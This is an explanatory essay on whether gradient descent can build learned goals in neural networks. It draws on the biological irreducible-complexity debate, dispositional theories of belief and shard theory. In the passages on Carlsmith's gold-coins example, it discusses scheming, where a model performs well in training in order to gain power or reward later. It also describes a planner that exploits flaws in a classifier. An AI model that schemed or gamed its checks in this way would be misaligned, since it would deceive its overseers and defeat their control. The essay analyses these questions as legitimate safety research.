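# Learned goals in neural networks as graded, distributed dispositions

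## What is the irreducible-complexity argument, and how does it apply to learned goals?

A neural network, such as a chatbot or most other modern AI systems, is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Developers train the program by adjusting these numbers until it does well on some measure of performance. The finished system's goals, if it has any, come from training, since developers do not write them into the program. A learned goal, in the loosest sense, is an outcome that the system tends to bring about across a range of situations. AI safety researchers want to know which goals training can produce, because a system could score well while pursuing something its developers never intended.

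Training, like natural selection, builds things through many small changes that improve performance. If a goal has several parts and none of them helps until all are in place, no small change towards that goal would improve performance, and training would have no way to build it. Writers on AI apply this reasoning mainly to scheming, which means performing well in training as a strategy for gaining power later. The reasoning comes from an older argument against evolution, known as irreducible complexity. Biologists reject that argument, and their reasons help to locate the weak points of the version about AI.

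### The argument in biology, and the replies

Charles Darwin wrote in 1859 that his theory would "absolutely break down" if anyone could point to a complex organ that "could not possibly have been formed by numerous, successive, slight modifications". He added that he could find no such case.

Michael Behe, a biochemist at Lehigh University and an advocate of intelligent design, argued in *Darwin's Black Box* (1996) that some biological systems are irreducibly complex. By the definition he repeated in *Reply to My Critics* (2001), such a system has "several well-matched, interacting parts that contribute to the basic function", and "removal of any one of the parts causes the system to effectively cease functioning". His example was a mousetrap, which catches no mice at all without its spring, hammer or platform. Behe thought that the bacterial flagellum (a rotating tail that drives some bacteria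 through liquid) and the chain of reactions that clots blood were also like this. He reasoned that a precursor lacking a part would not work and that natural selection can only favour things that work, so gradual improvement of the same function could not have produced these systems.

Behe's claim reached court after a Pennsylvania school board voted to make pupils aware of intelligent design. In *Kitzmiller v. Dover Area School District* (2005), the US District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania found that peer-reviewed research had refuted the claim and that the scientific community at large had rejected it.

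The main reply is much older than Behe's book. In 1918 the geneticist Hermann Muller argued that evolution ought to produce interlocking systems, because a part that was at first "merely an asset" becomes necessary once other parts have changed to depend on it. Orr, an evolutionary biologist, explained the process in *Darwin v. Intelligent Design (Again)*, his 1996 review of Behe's book. Part A does a job, perhaps badly. Part B is added and helps, although A could still do the job alone. Later A changes in a way that works only when B is there, so losing B becomes fatal. After enough of these changes, every part is indispensable, even though the system worked at every stage. Orr thought programmers would recognise the pattern, because they improve a program one line at a time, keep it running throughout, and may end up with a program that needs every line.

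Biochemists have since reproduced Muller's step in the laboratory. Schulz, Zarzycki and colleagues (2024), in *Layered entrenchment maintains essentiality in the evolution of Form I Rubisco complexes*, studied reconstructed ancestors of Rubisco, the enzyme that captures carbon dioxide in photosynthesis. The most ancient versions work on their own, but later ones fail unless a small accessory protein binds to them. The group had already found that a single historical mutation makes the ancestral enzyme clump into useless fibres when the accessory protein is missing. In the 2024 study, three other mutations cut the enzyme's activity by about 90% without the protein, and adding the protein restored almost all of it. When the group reversed changes at 14 sites in the later enzyme, the clumping stopped, but the enzyme still did nothing on its own. The mutations behind the clumping do not seem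 to have improved the enzyme when they arose, so a part can become essential without any gain in performance at that step. How much a system depends on its parts today is therefore poor evidence of how hard it was to build.

Behe granted that Orr had exposed an ambiguity, and he proposed adding one word to the definition, so that the system must *necessarily* consist of several parts. This excludes any job that a single part could do alone, even badly. In his account, a flagellum needs a paddle, a rotor and a motor before it can swim at all, so there is no lone part A to start from. The change blocks the simplest form of Muller's reply, but Behe must then also show that the parts had no other use before they came together.

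The parts of a complex system often had other functions before they joined it, a change biologists call exaptation. The flagellum shares several components with the type III secretion system, a needle-like structure through which *Salmonella* and other bacteria inject toxins, which suggests a common ancestry. The biologist Kenneth Miller made the same point about the mousetrap. A school friend of his had taken a couple of pieces off a broken one and used the rest as a catapult for spitballs. Critics of Behe do not all give exaptation the same weight. Orr doubted that evolution often recruits several finished parts at once, which he compared to hoping that half a car's transmission would turn out to help with the airbags. His doubt has less force where parts change function one at a time.

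A system can also lose a support it once needed. Builders hold up a stone arch with a wooden frame until the last stone is in, and then take the frame away. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith suggested in 1985 that the interlocking chemistry of cells had once depended on similar scaffolding. Theobald (2006), in *The Mullerian Two-Step*, gives the simpler example of a crude bridge made of three stones in a row. Someone lays a flat slab across the top and then pulls out the middle stone. Each of the three remaining pieces is now indispensable, yet people could cross the bridge at every stage. Theobald observes that Behe's reasoning covers only histories in which parts are added, whereas evolution also alters and removes them.

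Behe's test removes a part from a finished system, but the dispute is about how the system came together. Behe conceded this in 2001, when he wrote of an "asymmetry" between his definition and the task facing natural selection. By then he had offered a second definition, which calls a pathway irreducibly complex if it contains necessary steps that selection does not favour. The degree of complexity is the number of such steps. This definition is more useful for thinking about AI because it directly concerns whether each step brings a benefit.

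### An experiment with and without partial credit

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues reported an experiment in which they could choose which steps would be rewarded. They used Avida, a software platform in which short programs copy themselves with random errors and compete for processing time. Each population began with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program that could only replicate. A program that evolved the ability to perform a logical operation on two 32-bit strings received extra processing time, and so copied itself faster.

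The hardest of the nine rewarded operations was EQU ("equals"), which outputs a 1 wherever the two strings agree and a 0 wherever they differ. Only one of the 26 available instructions, nand, performs logic. EQU needs at least five uses of nand, coordinated with many other instructions, and the shortest program for EQU that the experimenters could write by hand had 19 instructions. Harder operations earned larger rewards, with the simplest doubling a program's rate of energy intake and EQU multiplying it by 32. A program received no reward for an operation if even one of the 32 bits was wrong.

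When the experimenters rewarded all nine operations, EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. When they rewarded only EQU, it evolved in none of 50. Too little searching doesn't explain this failure, because these populations tried about 21.5 million different genomes on average, compared with 12.2 million in the populations rewarded for all nine operations. The experimenters also tested 36 intermediate regimes, each with ten populations, where they withheld the reward for one or two of the simpler operations. EQU evolved in 124 of these 360 populations, and at least once under every regime, so it needed rewards for some simpler operations but not for any particular one.

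Lenski and colleagues traced one successful lineage mutation by mutation. EQU appeared at the 111th step. Of those 111 steps, 45 raised the organism's fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. The first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and knocking out any one of 35 of them destroyed the ability. By Behe's 1996 test, it was irreducibly complex. Yet 22 of those 35 instructions also served simpler operations, and nearly all of the 35 were in place before any program in the lineage had performed EQU.

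The mutation just before EQU appeared knocked out one of the simplest operations and cut fitness by more than half. When the experimenters reversed it in the first program to perform EQU, that program could no longer perform EQU. The lineage had survived a necessary but harmful step by luck, and Behe's second definition counts steps of this kind.

The result partly supports both sides of the argument about AI. A system can fail completely when it loses any part and still have evolved step by step, so a removal test cannot show that small steps could not have produced it. But the zero out of 50 confirms the central claim of the irreducible-complexity argument, that a search by small steps can fail where half-built structures earn no reward. The experimenters anticipated the complaint that they had "stacked the deck" by choosing a feature that could grow out of simpler useful ones, and they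 answered that evolutionary theory requires this. That is a good answer for biology, but it leaves the main question about AI open, because nobody can assume that the training score rewards the early stages of any given goal.

Partial credit here means an improvement in score that a half-formed structure already brings. In Avida, EQU had no reward for near misses, so partial credit came from other operations that happened to use many of the same instructions.

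### How training changes a network

The adjustable numbers in a network are its parameters, and a large language model has billions of them. Training adjusts them to improve a score. When a model learns to predict text, the score is the loss, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. Training lowers the loss. In reinforcement learning, the score is a reward, which training raises. The system attempts a task, a person or a program grades the attempt, and training makes well-graded behaviour more likely. Developers typically start with text prediction on an enormous body of data, then fine-tune the network, which means training it further on a smaller and more specific set of examples or graded attempts. Fine-tuning therefore starts from whatever abilities and tendencies the network already has.

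The usual method for adjusting parameters is gradient descent, often abbreviated to SGD (for stochastic gradient descent, because it works on random samples of the data). For each parameter $\theta$ it calculates how much the loss $L$ would change if that parameter moved by a tiny amount, and then it moves the parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}$$

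The fraction is the slope of the loss with respect to the parameter, and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the step. Suppose that raising some parameter by 0.001 would lower the loss by 0.0002. The slope is then −0.2, and with $\eta$ at 0.01 the update raises the parameter by 0.002. Training updates every parameter this way at once, then repeats the procedure many times, each time with a fresh sample of data. If the goal is to maximize a reward instead of minimizing a loss, the update has the opposite sign.

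The slope depends only on the immediate surroundings of the current parameters. If a change does nothing alone, its slope is zero and the update does not make it, even if it would be very useful combined with a second change that has not happened yet. Here, a setting of the parameters is reachable if small steps of this kind can get there from the current one.

The slope is also an average over examples, so training can get stuck in a different way. *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025), which proposes a method for growing networks during training, uses the term "immediate adaptive potential" for the net pull on a parameter over a batch of examples. That net pull can be zero even when individual examples pull hard in opposite directions. A half-formed tendency that helps in some situations and does equal harm in others may therefore get no net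 pull, even if every part of it is useful and it lacks only a way of being switched off where it does harm.

### The argument applied to goals

Applied to a learned goal, the argument has three premises.

1. The goal needs several parts, and it does not steer behaviour at all until every part is present. *(The graded view denies this.)*
2. No part improves the training score until the others are present. *(The graded view denies this too.)*
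3. Gradient descent moves only by small changes, each in a direction that improves the score.
4. Therefore gradient descent does not reach the goal.

A conjunctive goal is one for which premise 2 is true. On the graded view, a network's goals are tendencies that vary in strength or scope, so a network can have a goal weakly or only in some contexts. Defenders of this view expect weak and partial versions of a goal to affect behaviour and, in many cases, to improve the score. They accept premise 3 as an approximation. It is only an approximation because a step that helps on one sample of data may hurt on the next. It is a separate question whether this noise could help a network acquire a conjunctive goal, as a lucky mutation helped EQU evolve.

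In *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses an example from the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. A system has learned to care about collecting gold coins within an episode, meaning a single training attempt. Dropping the time limit is a simple change that would make it care about gold coins over all time. The system might then work out that performing well now would let it collect far more coins later, and its reward in training could rise as a result. Carlsmith objects that gradient descent cannot jump from the first goal to the second. It needs a series of tiny changes, each of which already brings some of the benefit, and it is not clear that each small extension of the time limit would bring any. He adds that the difficulty grows if training must also build new machinery for strategic reasoning instead of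 redirecting machinery that the system already uses to pursue goals.

The example shows that premise 2 can hold even if premise 1 is false, because a goal can come in degrees without each degree improving the score. A time horizon comes in degrees, since a system can care about the next minute, the next day or the next decade. But if a horizon slightly longer than the episode earns no more reward than the original, training has no reward signal favoring the longer one. EQU was the reverse case. It was all or nothing, but evolution still reached it through other rewarded operations.

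Where the goal is stored is also a separate question. A mousetrap's function is spread over several parts but is still all-or-nothing. If researchers found that a network's goal was distributed, meaning that many internal components produced it together and none of them was the goal by itself, they would still not know whether half of those components would have produced half of the behaviour, or whether half of the behaviour would have scored any better than none. Deleting one component and seeing the goal disappear would not settle whether the goal could have developed gradually, because the Rubisco and EQU experiments both produced complete dependence on parts that had arrived gradually.

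Premise 2 also requires that the separate parts not improve the score at all, whether by serving this goal or by any other route. Otherwise training will build them for unrelated reasons, much as bacteria could have had parts of a flagellum before they had a flagellum. For large language models, this requirement is hard to believe of the more general parts. Predicting text well requires knowledge of how the world works, including how people train AI systems, and solving long tasks requires planning. Carlsmith remarks that a capable model might be quite close to understanding its own situation as soon as it has finished learning to predict text. The connection between such abilities and a particular long-term aim could still be missing. The argument then depends on whether the first weak form of that connection improves the score.

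Carlsmith considers incrementalism a relatively strong objection to the gold-coins story, but he does not claim that it settles the question. He allows that gradient descent may "find a way" with so many parameters. *On the Origin of Samples* (2016), a paper about attributing a sample to the process that produced it, makes a similar point about biology. It discusses Darwin's test alongside the fact that human DNA has some three billion base pairs. The reasoning is that in a space with that many dimensions, at least one route probably leads to a given successful design. People make similar arguments about networks with millions of connections.

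The Avida results suggest some caution here. The 50 populations that failed to evolve EQU could in principle have produced the same genomes as the populations that succeeded, because the experimenters had only stopped rewarding the intermediate operations and had not removed any possible programs. A large number of parameters therefore counts against the argument only to the extent that it adds routes whose individual steps improve the score.

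## What does it mean to call a goal a graded, distributed disposition?

Calling a goal distributed means that it is stored across many parts of the network, and calling it graded means that it comes in degrees. It is a separate claim that each small step towards the goal improves the training score. Any of these three claims can be true without the others.

The mousetrap is distributed, but it is not graded or useful at each step, because it catches no mice until every part is in place.

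A goal can also come in degrees while being stored in one place and having no effect on the training score. Suppose a single number in a delivery robot's program sets how far the robot will detour to avoid a puddle. If the developers train the robot only in dry weather, its score will be the same whatever the number is.

Finally, steps can earn credit even if one number controls the behaviour and the behaviour is all-or-nothing. Suppose a network has to choose between left and right, left is correct, and one parameter $\theta$ sets the probability $p$ that the network gives to left:

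$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta}}$$

After training, the network always takes the more probable turn, which is right when $\theta$ is below zero and left when $\theta$ is above zero. But the training loss, $-\ln p$, falls from 2.13 when $\theta$ is −2 to 1.31 when $\theta$ is −1, even though the network would turn right at both values. The probability changes by degrees while the turn stays the same, so anyone who calls a goal graded has to specify what they are measuring.

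### Dispositions and their degrees

A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances. Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, puts this as a conditional: if condition C holds, object O will enter state S, or is likely to. For example, salt is soluble even in the packet, because it tends to dissolve when put in water.

Suppose an agent (a system that acts in some environment) moves through mazes that each contain one coin. It goes for the coin in 90% of mazes when the coin is near and in 40% when the coin is far. These percentages measure the strength of the agent's tendency to go for the coin, and the range of distances over which they stay high is the tendency's scope. An overall percentage would hide the effect of distance. If the coin is near in half the mazes, the agent goes for it 65% of the time, the same as an agent that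 goes for 65% of coins at any distance. If the coin is instead near in 80% of mazes, the first agent's figure rises to 80% and the second's stays at 65%, although neither agent has changed.

A low percentage does not always mean a weak goal. Schwitzgebel's example is Joe, who believes there is beer in his fridge but is too stingy to offer it to a guest. His failure to offer the beer doesn't show that he lacks the belief. The maze agent might likewise miss distant coins because it gets lost. Experimenters could check by putting a distant coin at the end of a straight corridor. If the figure rose to 90%, the original 40% would mostly have measured how well the agent navigates.

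On Schwitzgebel's account, to believe something is to match, well enough, a cluster of dispositions that people associate with that belief. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge tends to say so, to look there when she wants a beer, and to feel surprised if it has gone. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient. The more of them a person has, and the more central they are, the more accurate it is to say she has the belief. *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) extends this account to desires and values. Valuing your marriage includes saying that you do, spending time on its problems without resentment, and being alarmed if your spouse seems to be losing interest. Schwitzgebel's clusters also include conscious feelings, but to ask what training can build, we need only consider behaviour and the internal processing that leads to it.

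The account allows for people who are between having an attitude and lacking it. One of Schwitzgebel's cases is Geraldine, whose teenage son smokes marijuana. She sincerely denies this to friends and to her husband, but she is afraid and suspicious when her son comes home late with bloodshot eyes, and in some moods she would admit it to her therapist. Schwitzgebel thinks that someone could know everything about Geraldine and still have no yes-or-no answer to whether she believes it. He distinguishes this from low confidence, such as being 60% sure. In some situations Geraldine is quite confident that her son smokes marijuana, and in others she is quite confident that he doesn't. Similarly, an agent that goes for every coin in bright mazes and avoids every coin in dark ones may collect half the coins overall, but it does not have a mild liking for coins.

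Clusters can also overlap. A former neighbour of Schwitzgebel's, whom he calls Ethan, owned an expensive pickup truck but said he couldn't afford a four-year college. If Ethan's choices generally fitted this pattern, he wanted the truck more than the education, valued it more, and thought it more important. This desire, value and belief rest on nearly the same dispositions. Similarly, if the coin is the only shiny thing in every training maze, an agent that wants coins will behave there like one that wants shiny things, so training cannot reward one tendency over the other.

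The main rival to this account is representationalism, the view that believing something means storing a representation of it in the mind, in a form that plays the right part in thinking. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, argues that this view has trouble with gradual changes of belief and with in-between cases. Representationalists can reply that storage may be all-or-nothing even if access is not. Perhaps Geraldine has stored both "he smokes" and "he doesn't", and different situations bring up different ones. Similarly, the maze agent might have one fixed coin goal, which some other mechanism switches on in 90% of mazes with near coins and 40% of mazes with far ones. Graded behaviour is therefore compatible with a goal that is either present or absent internally.

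### Several tendencies in the same space

A network's internal state at any moment is a list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A feature or tendency can correspond to a direction in this space, and the tendency grows stronger as the point moves further in that direction. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions by giving them overlapping directions.

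The smallest useful example has three tendencies in two dimensions. Say they are going for coins, avoiding walls and turning left. Give them directions of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart:

$$u_1 = (1, 0), \quad u_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \quad u_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

If the network's state is the point $w$, the strength of each tendency is $s_i = w \cdot u_i$, which is how far $w$ lies along the direction $u_i$. Moving $w$ by one unit along $u_1$ raises the coin tendency by 1 and lowers each of the other two by 0.5, because the cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5. The three directions add up to zero, so the three strengths always do too, and no movement can change one tendency alone. If one strength stays fixed, any changes in the other two must be equal and opposite.

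Real networks can limit this interference. With more dimensions, directions can be closer to perpendicular, and for two directions at 95 degrees, raising one tendency by 1 shifts the other by only about −0.09. Many networks also contain steps that replace negative numbers with zero. In the example, if the coin tendency is at 1 and the others are at −0.5, such a step sets both of the others to 0, which removes the interference. But two tendencies that are active together still weaken each other. Adding $u_1$ and $u_2$ gives each a strength of 0.5 instead of 1.

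Superposition complicates the idea of credit for a half-formed goal. Suppose each unit of the coin tendency adds 3 points to the training score, and each unit of either of the other two tendencies adds 4. If raising the coin tendency by 1 unit lowers each of the others by half a unit, the score gains 3 points and loses 4. Training would then weaken the coin tendency even though going for coins is useful. If the other two tendencies were harmful instead, training could strengthen coin-seeking even if coins earned nothing. Something similar happened in Avida, where many of the instructions needed for EQU arrived because they also served simpler operations.

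### Can one belief or goal be separated from the rest?

Philosophers argued about distributed storage long before chatbots. *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (Ramsey, Stich and Garon, 1990) starts from the ordinary assumption that beliefs and desires are separate items, any of which may be active or idle on a given occasion. For example, Alice wants to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, and she can do both at the office. When she goes there, people assume there is a fact about whether the first desire caused the trip, or the second, or both.

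They then built a network in which it is hard to find separate items. It had 16 input units, four hidden units between input and output, and one output unit. They trained it to classify 16 sentences, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have fleas" (false), until its output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also gave the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not in the training set, so it had learned more than a list. But no part of it stored a particular sentence. Each sentence depended on many connections, each of which helped with many sentences. A second network, trained on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs", differed from the first in many places, and no identifiable part of it held the extra fact.

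Ramsey and colleagues concluded that if human memory works like this, beliefs and desires as people ordinarily think of them do not exist. They did not claim that memory works like this. Their comparison of the two networks is weaker than it looks, because networks that start training from different random values usually end up different throughout, even when they learn the same list. The extra sentence may therefore account for little of the difference.

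A more basic problem is that spread-out storage can still hold separate items. In the example with three tendencies, two of the directions use both dimensions, but each tendency has its own direction, and anyone who knows that direction can read off the tendency's strength. Ramsey and colleagues considered whether a belief might be a pattern of activity in the hidden units, but objected that patterns come and go, while people keep beliefs they are not using. They also considered dispositions to produce such patterns, which do last, but thought these too entangled for anyone to say that one had played a part on some occasion and another had not. They conceded that finding a hidden, separable encoding would seriously undermine their argument. Researchers have looked for one in a trained network that solves mazes.

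Whether a network's goals have separate internal mechanisms affects what people can sensibly ask about its motives. Suppose a chatbot gives an honest answer that also pleases the user. If honesty and pleasing the user have separate directions inside the network, an experimenter could weaken one and see whether the answer changes. If they depend on exactly the same mechanisms, there may be no fact about which of them produced the answer.

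### Goal slots and messy goals

On the opposite view, a goal is a separate part of the system. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) describes a system with a "goal slot" and a "goal-pursuing engine", which includes the system's knowledge of the world, its planning ability and its other skills. Changing what is in the slot would immediately direct the whole engine at a new goal, without changing that knowledge or those skills. Carlsmith calls this clean goal-directedness. In messy goal-directedness, the pursuit of goals emerges from a "tangled kludge" of habits, impulses and desires that different situations set off, and it is hard to say which parts are goals and which are beliefs or skills. Proponents of shard theory, which explains goals in terms of such situation-dependent tendencies, think that people are like this.

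Carlsmith treats the difference between general reasoning and local habits as a spectrum, and suspects that humans are somewhere in the middle. People often do a decent job at a task they have never done before, which suggests general reasoning. But someone may not want a cookie until she walks past the jar, and a bond trader may succeed through rules of thumb that would fail in cryptocurrency. Carlsmith expects similar pressures on AI systems, with varied tasks favouring general reasoning and fast work within a narrow range favouring local habits. He says he is not fully clear on the distinction, partly because even the cleanest system consists of small computations that do not look goal-directed.

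Whether a network has a goal slot affects the irreducible-complexity argument. With a slot, a small internal change might produce a very different goal. Without one, training may have to alter many habits and patterns of attention. Carlsmith asks the reader to imagine a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family in the near future, and doubts that any tiny adjustment to his synapses would make him care above all about the distant future. Needing many changes seems to make messy goals harder to reach. But each altered habit may also affect behaviour by itself, which would let training reward or penalise it along the way. So messiness can increase both the number of changes needed and the number that affect the score, and it is unclear which effect matters more.

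Another of Carlsmith's examples shows how, in a messy system that mixes values with skills, two goals that call for the same actions could still lead to different scores. Bob, who loves animals, takes a job on a factory farm so that he can donate his wages to animal charities. Fred takes the same job because he enjoys the work. They are equally intelligent and fit, but Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob's compassion makes him gentler with the animals and his horror distracts him. If people had clean goal slots, Bob would do the job as well as Fred.

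Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, argue that training is unlikely to produce a goal slot. They are replying to the argument that training will probably produce schemers because so many possible goals would lead a system to scheme. They think this way of counting is tempting only if one thinks of the goal as a separate thing that explains the rest of the system's behaviour, a view they call goal realism. They prefer goal reductionism, on which a system learns many habits that different contexts activate, and "goal" is a convenient summary of the resulting behaviour.

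Their main objection to goal slots is inefficiency. They quote the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that a system able to pursue any goal must keep much information that is useless for its current goal and give up shortcuts that work only for that goal. They add that training a whole network for a task generally works better than assembling it from separately trained, reusable modules. These are good reasons to doubt that training produces complete separation. They are weaker reasons to doubt partial separation, because a system that has to do thousands of different tasks benefits more from general planning. Chatbots already take new tasks from whatever users type, with no change to their parameters. However, the tendencies that determine which instructions a chatbot follows or refuses are in its parameters and may still be messy.

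Belrose and Pope also argue that an explicit internal objective might not determine what a system does. They imagine a hospital planning system that asks a language model for many possible plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. If the system considers a modest number of plans, its choice depends heavily on what the language model tends to suggest. If it considers an enormous number, it would find plans that exploit flaws in the classifier, such as having staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate. They don't think it would start blackmailing the hospital's managers to prevent lawsuits. They acknowledge that real systems are unlikely to search so crudely, but expect the same basic dynamics. The example shows that finding an objective inside a network would not be enough to predict its behaviour. It is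 less convincing as a prediction about systems that can plan and notice when a plan defeats its own purpose.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that the theory of natural selection could not settle whether a frog aims at flies or at small black dots, because snapping at either catches the same flies. Belrose and Pope reply that the frog has no precise inner aim for evolution to settle. Its behaviour fits both descriptions, much as Ethan's fits a desire and a belief. This answer is reasonable for a frog surrounded by flies, but the two descriptions predict different behaviour when someone flicks black pellets past the frog. AI safety researchers worry most about unfamiliar situations like this, and Belrose and Pope say it is an open question which patterns of behaviour will become stronger in them.

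Habits alone also don't easily explain how agents combine goals. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe a rat that can reach a big piece of cheese by different routes. It takes one path if it also wants a small blue piece along the way, and another if it also wants a small pink piece. Averaging the two paths could take the rat straight to the big cheese, missing both small pieces. A rat that wanted all three would plan a new route. To do this, an agent must combine its goals before it chooses its actions, which a sum of habits does not do. The mechanism for combining goals could still be distributed and work better in some situations than in others. But an agent that handles many new combinations well is closer to the clean end of Carlsmith's spectrum.

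### Does the word "disposition" explain anything?

An obvious objection to calling a goal a disposition is that "the agent goes for coins because it is disposed to" explains no more than "salt dissolves because it is soluble". The objection is right about causes. A chemist explains solubility by the way water molecules pull the salt apart, and mental dispositions need the same kind of explanation. For example, people asked to pick the spades and clubs out of a pack of cards are faster and make fewer mistakes than people asked to pick out the cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts, even though both groups are looking for the same cards. Representationalists explain the difference by the form in which people store the instruction, since "neither" adds work, whereas a list of dispositions can only record that one group is slower. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional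 stereotypes*, also reject Schwitzgebel's account, arguing that his changes to older versions of dispositionalism do not succeed.

Schwitzgebel calls his account superficial, and intends it to be. He imagines that a brain scanner finds the sentence "giraffes are born six feet tall" stored in Andi's head. But Andi would guess three feet if asked, and would be surprised if a zookeeper told her it was six. Schwitzgebel thinks she plainly does not believe the stored sentence. By the same standard, if researchers found a component that seemed to represent "collect coins" in a network that would never go for a coin in any maze, the network would not have that goal. This standard is sensible for questions about training, because developers calculate the score from what the network does, and a stored goal that never affects behaviour does not affect the score. Schwitzgebel does not rule out a deeper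 account, and wrote in a blog post, *dispositionalism vs representationalism* (2016), that he would abandon dispositionalism if someone found the structure that constitutes a particular belief.

Attributing a disposition to an agent also predicts what it will do in new situations. The claim that the agent goes for 40% of distant coins covers mazes that nobody has built yet, and building them could prove it wrong. The claim is less useful when conditions change. Suppose two agents both go for 90% of near coins and 40% of far ones, but one ignores many far coins because it sees poorly and the other because it prefers short walks. Brighter coins would help only the first agent, and faster travel would affect only the second. Predicting these differences requires some knowledge of what produces the disposition.

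The same is true of predicting the effects of training, because gradient descent changes dispositions only by adjusting parameters. Two agents could behave identically in every maze, but some small parameter change might strengthen coin-seeking in one while no small change would do so in the other. We therefore can't tell from the 40% alone whether further training could raise it.

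## How could reinforcement build a goal out of small tendencies?

Whether training could raise the maze agent's 40% depends on how training strengthens a tendency. Shard theory offers one possible explanation. Two AI alignment researchers, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, set it out in 2022, mainly to explain how people acquire their values, and they expect much of it to hold for artificial networks too. They claim that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that goals gradually grow out of these computations. They define a shard as "contextually activated computations which are downstream of similar historical reinforcement events". A shard may be as simple as a reflex or as complex as a career ambition.

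If a goal really does grow this way, the irreducible-complexity argument does not apply to it, because each stage already earns some reward.

### From a lucky sip to a habit

Pope and Turner's example is a baby who comes to want juice. *Shard Theory* (Udell, 2022) tells nearly the same story about a lollipop. The baby is born with a few reflexes, but the connections that will later control deliberate action are more or less random, so the baby flails. Eventually a hand pulls a red carton to the baby's mouth and some juice lands on the tongue. The sugar activates a simple, genetically specified reward circuit. This circuit cannot recognise juice, cartons or hands, and can only strengthen whatever the brain has just been doing. Udell suggests it might follow the crude rule of strengthening every computation that started in the last 30 seconds.

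Such a rule strengthens the arm movement, but also a kick and a turn of the head that had nothing to do with the juice. Repetition separates the useful movement from the others, because reaching for the carton keeps leading to juice, whereas kicking is as likely to come before something unpleasant as something pleasant. Udell expects useless movements to survive only as tics, if at all.

A small calculation shows how a reward in one place can change behaviour in another. Suppose the baby's chance of reaching for something is $p = 1/(1 + e^{-s})$, where $s$ is the sum of one number for each thing the baby notices. The numbers for "red carton", "kitchen", "bedroom" and "saucepan" all start at −1. When the carton is in the kitchen, $s$ is −2 and the baby reaches for it 12% of the time. After a reach that earns a reward $r$, a standard rule in reinforcement learning changes the number for each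 thing the baby noticed by

$$\Delta w = \eta \, r \, (1 - p)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. If $r$ and $\eta$ are both 1, a single sip adds 0.88 to "red carton" and 0.88 to "kitchen". The baby's chance of reaching for the carton in the kitchen rises to 44%. In the bedroom it rises from 12% to 25%, although the baby has never drunk juice there. Unfortunately, so does the chance of reaching for a saucepan in the kitchen. But a sip in the bedroom would add to "red carton" again and not to "kitchen", so after sips in many rooms the carton matters far more than any one room.

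At this stage the tendency only makes the child reach for a red carton that is close and in plain view. The child still gets sugar this way whenever an adult leaves juice within reach.

### Longer chains, and plans

Suppose the baby now cries for no particular reason, and an adult brings the carton over. Seeing the carton triggers the reach, the reach brings juice, and the reward strengthens both the crying and the reaching. Crying and then reaching gets the baby juice in more situations than reaching alone did. Udell calls simple behaviors like these subshards, and a typical shard is a chain of many of them.

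A baby learns to reach for the juice carton before it learns to cry for juice, and reaching earns reward by itself. Crying for juice would be useless without reaching, but because the baby can already reach, crying helps from the start. Parts A and B appear in the same order in Orr's account.

For longer chains to form, actions well before the juice must also get credit. Pope explains how this could happen using dog training, where a sound the trainer always makes before giving a treat becomes rewarding too. In the same way, the sight of an adult carrying a carton could come to reward the crying before any juice arrives. Lang (2023), in *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, pictures the result as a group of trees. Actions that lead directly to reward form the trunks, and each new branch is an action that leads to a situation already on a tree. The trees can grow gradually this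 way, but an action that doesn't lead to such a situation gets no credit, even if it might be useful as part of something larger.

Meanwhile the child's brain is learning in another way, by constantly predicting what it is about to see, hear and feel, and correcting itself when it is wrong. Udell thinks this is necessary because reward alone comes too rarely to train a capable system from a random start. Prediction gives the child a concept of juice that includes juice in a clear glass and juice in a carton behind a closed fridge door. Reward can then connect the juice habit to this concept, so that the child goes to the kitchen even when no carton is in sight, and gets whatever juice is there. Prediction had already taught the child where juice is, so reward did not have to, and the child's other habits use the same knowledge.

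Later the child can imagine several plans before choosing one. Pope and Turner describe the juice shard as "bidding" for plans that lead to juice, a metaphor for activity that has made such plans more likely to go ahead in the past, such as calling the taste of juice to mind while the child decides what to do. The child may now drag a chair to the fridge, although nobody has ever rewarded it for doing so. Other shards, perhaps for playing or for being with adults, affect the same decision.

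In this story, the child ends up wanting juice rather than reward itself. Pope calls reward the chisel that shapes an agent's values. Lang points out that if developers replaced an agent's reward with one that was always zero, some training methods would leave its parameters unchanged, so the agent would keep pursuing what it had learned to pursue.

Udell expects any tendency to gain some staying power if the network can represent it and it "marginally garners some additional reinforcement". Shard theory explains how a goal grows if its early forms earn a little extra reward, but it gives no reason to think that the early forms of every goal do.

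### What the theory predicts

Udell contrasts shard theory with the view that an agent learns one goal, picked more or less at random from those that fit its training, and with the view that it always aims at reward itself. Shard theory predicts that the agent learns several goals at once. If a child's juice always comes in red cartons from her grandmother, she should become drawn to sweet drinks, to red cartons and to her grandmother's company, each to some degree. Offering her an empty red carton, or juice from a stranger, would show how strong each attraction is.

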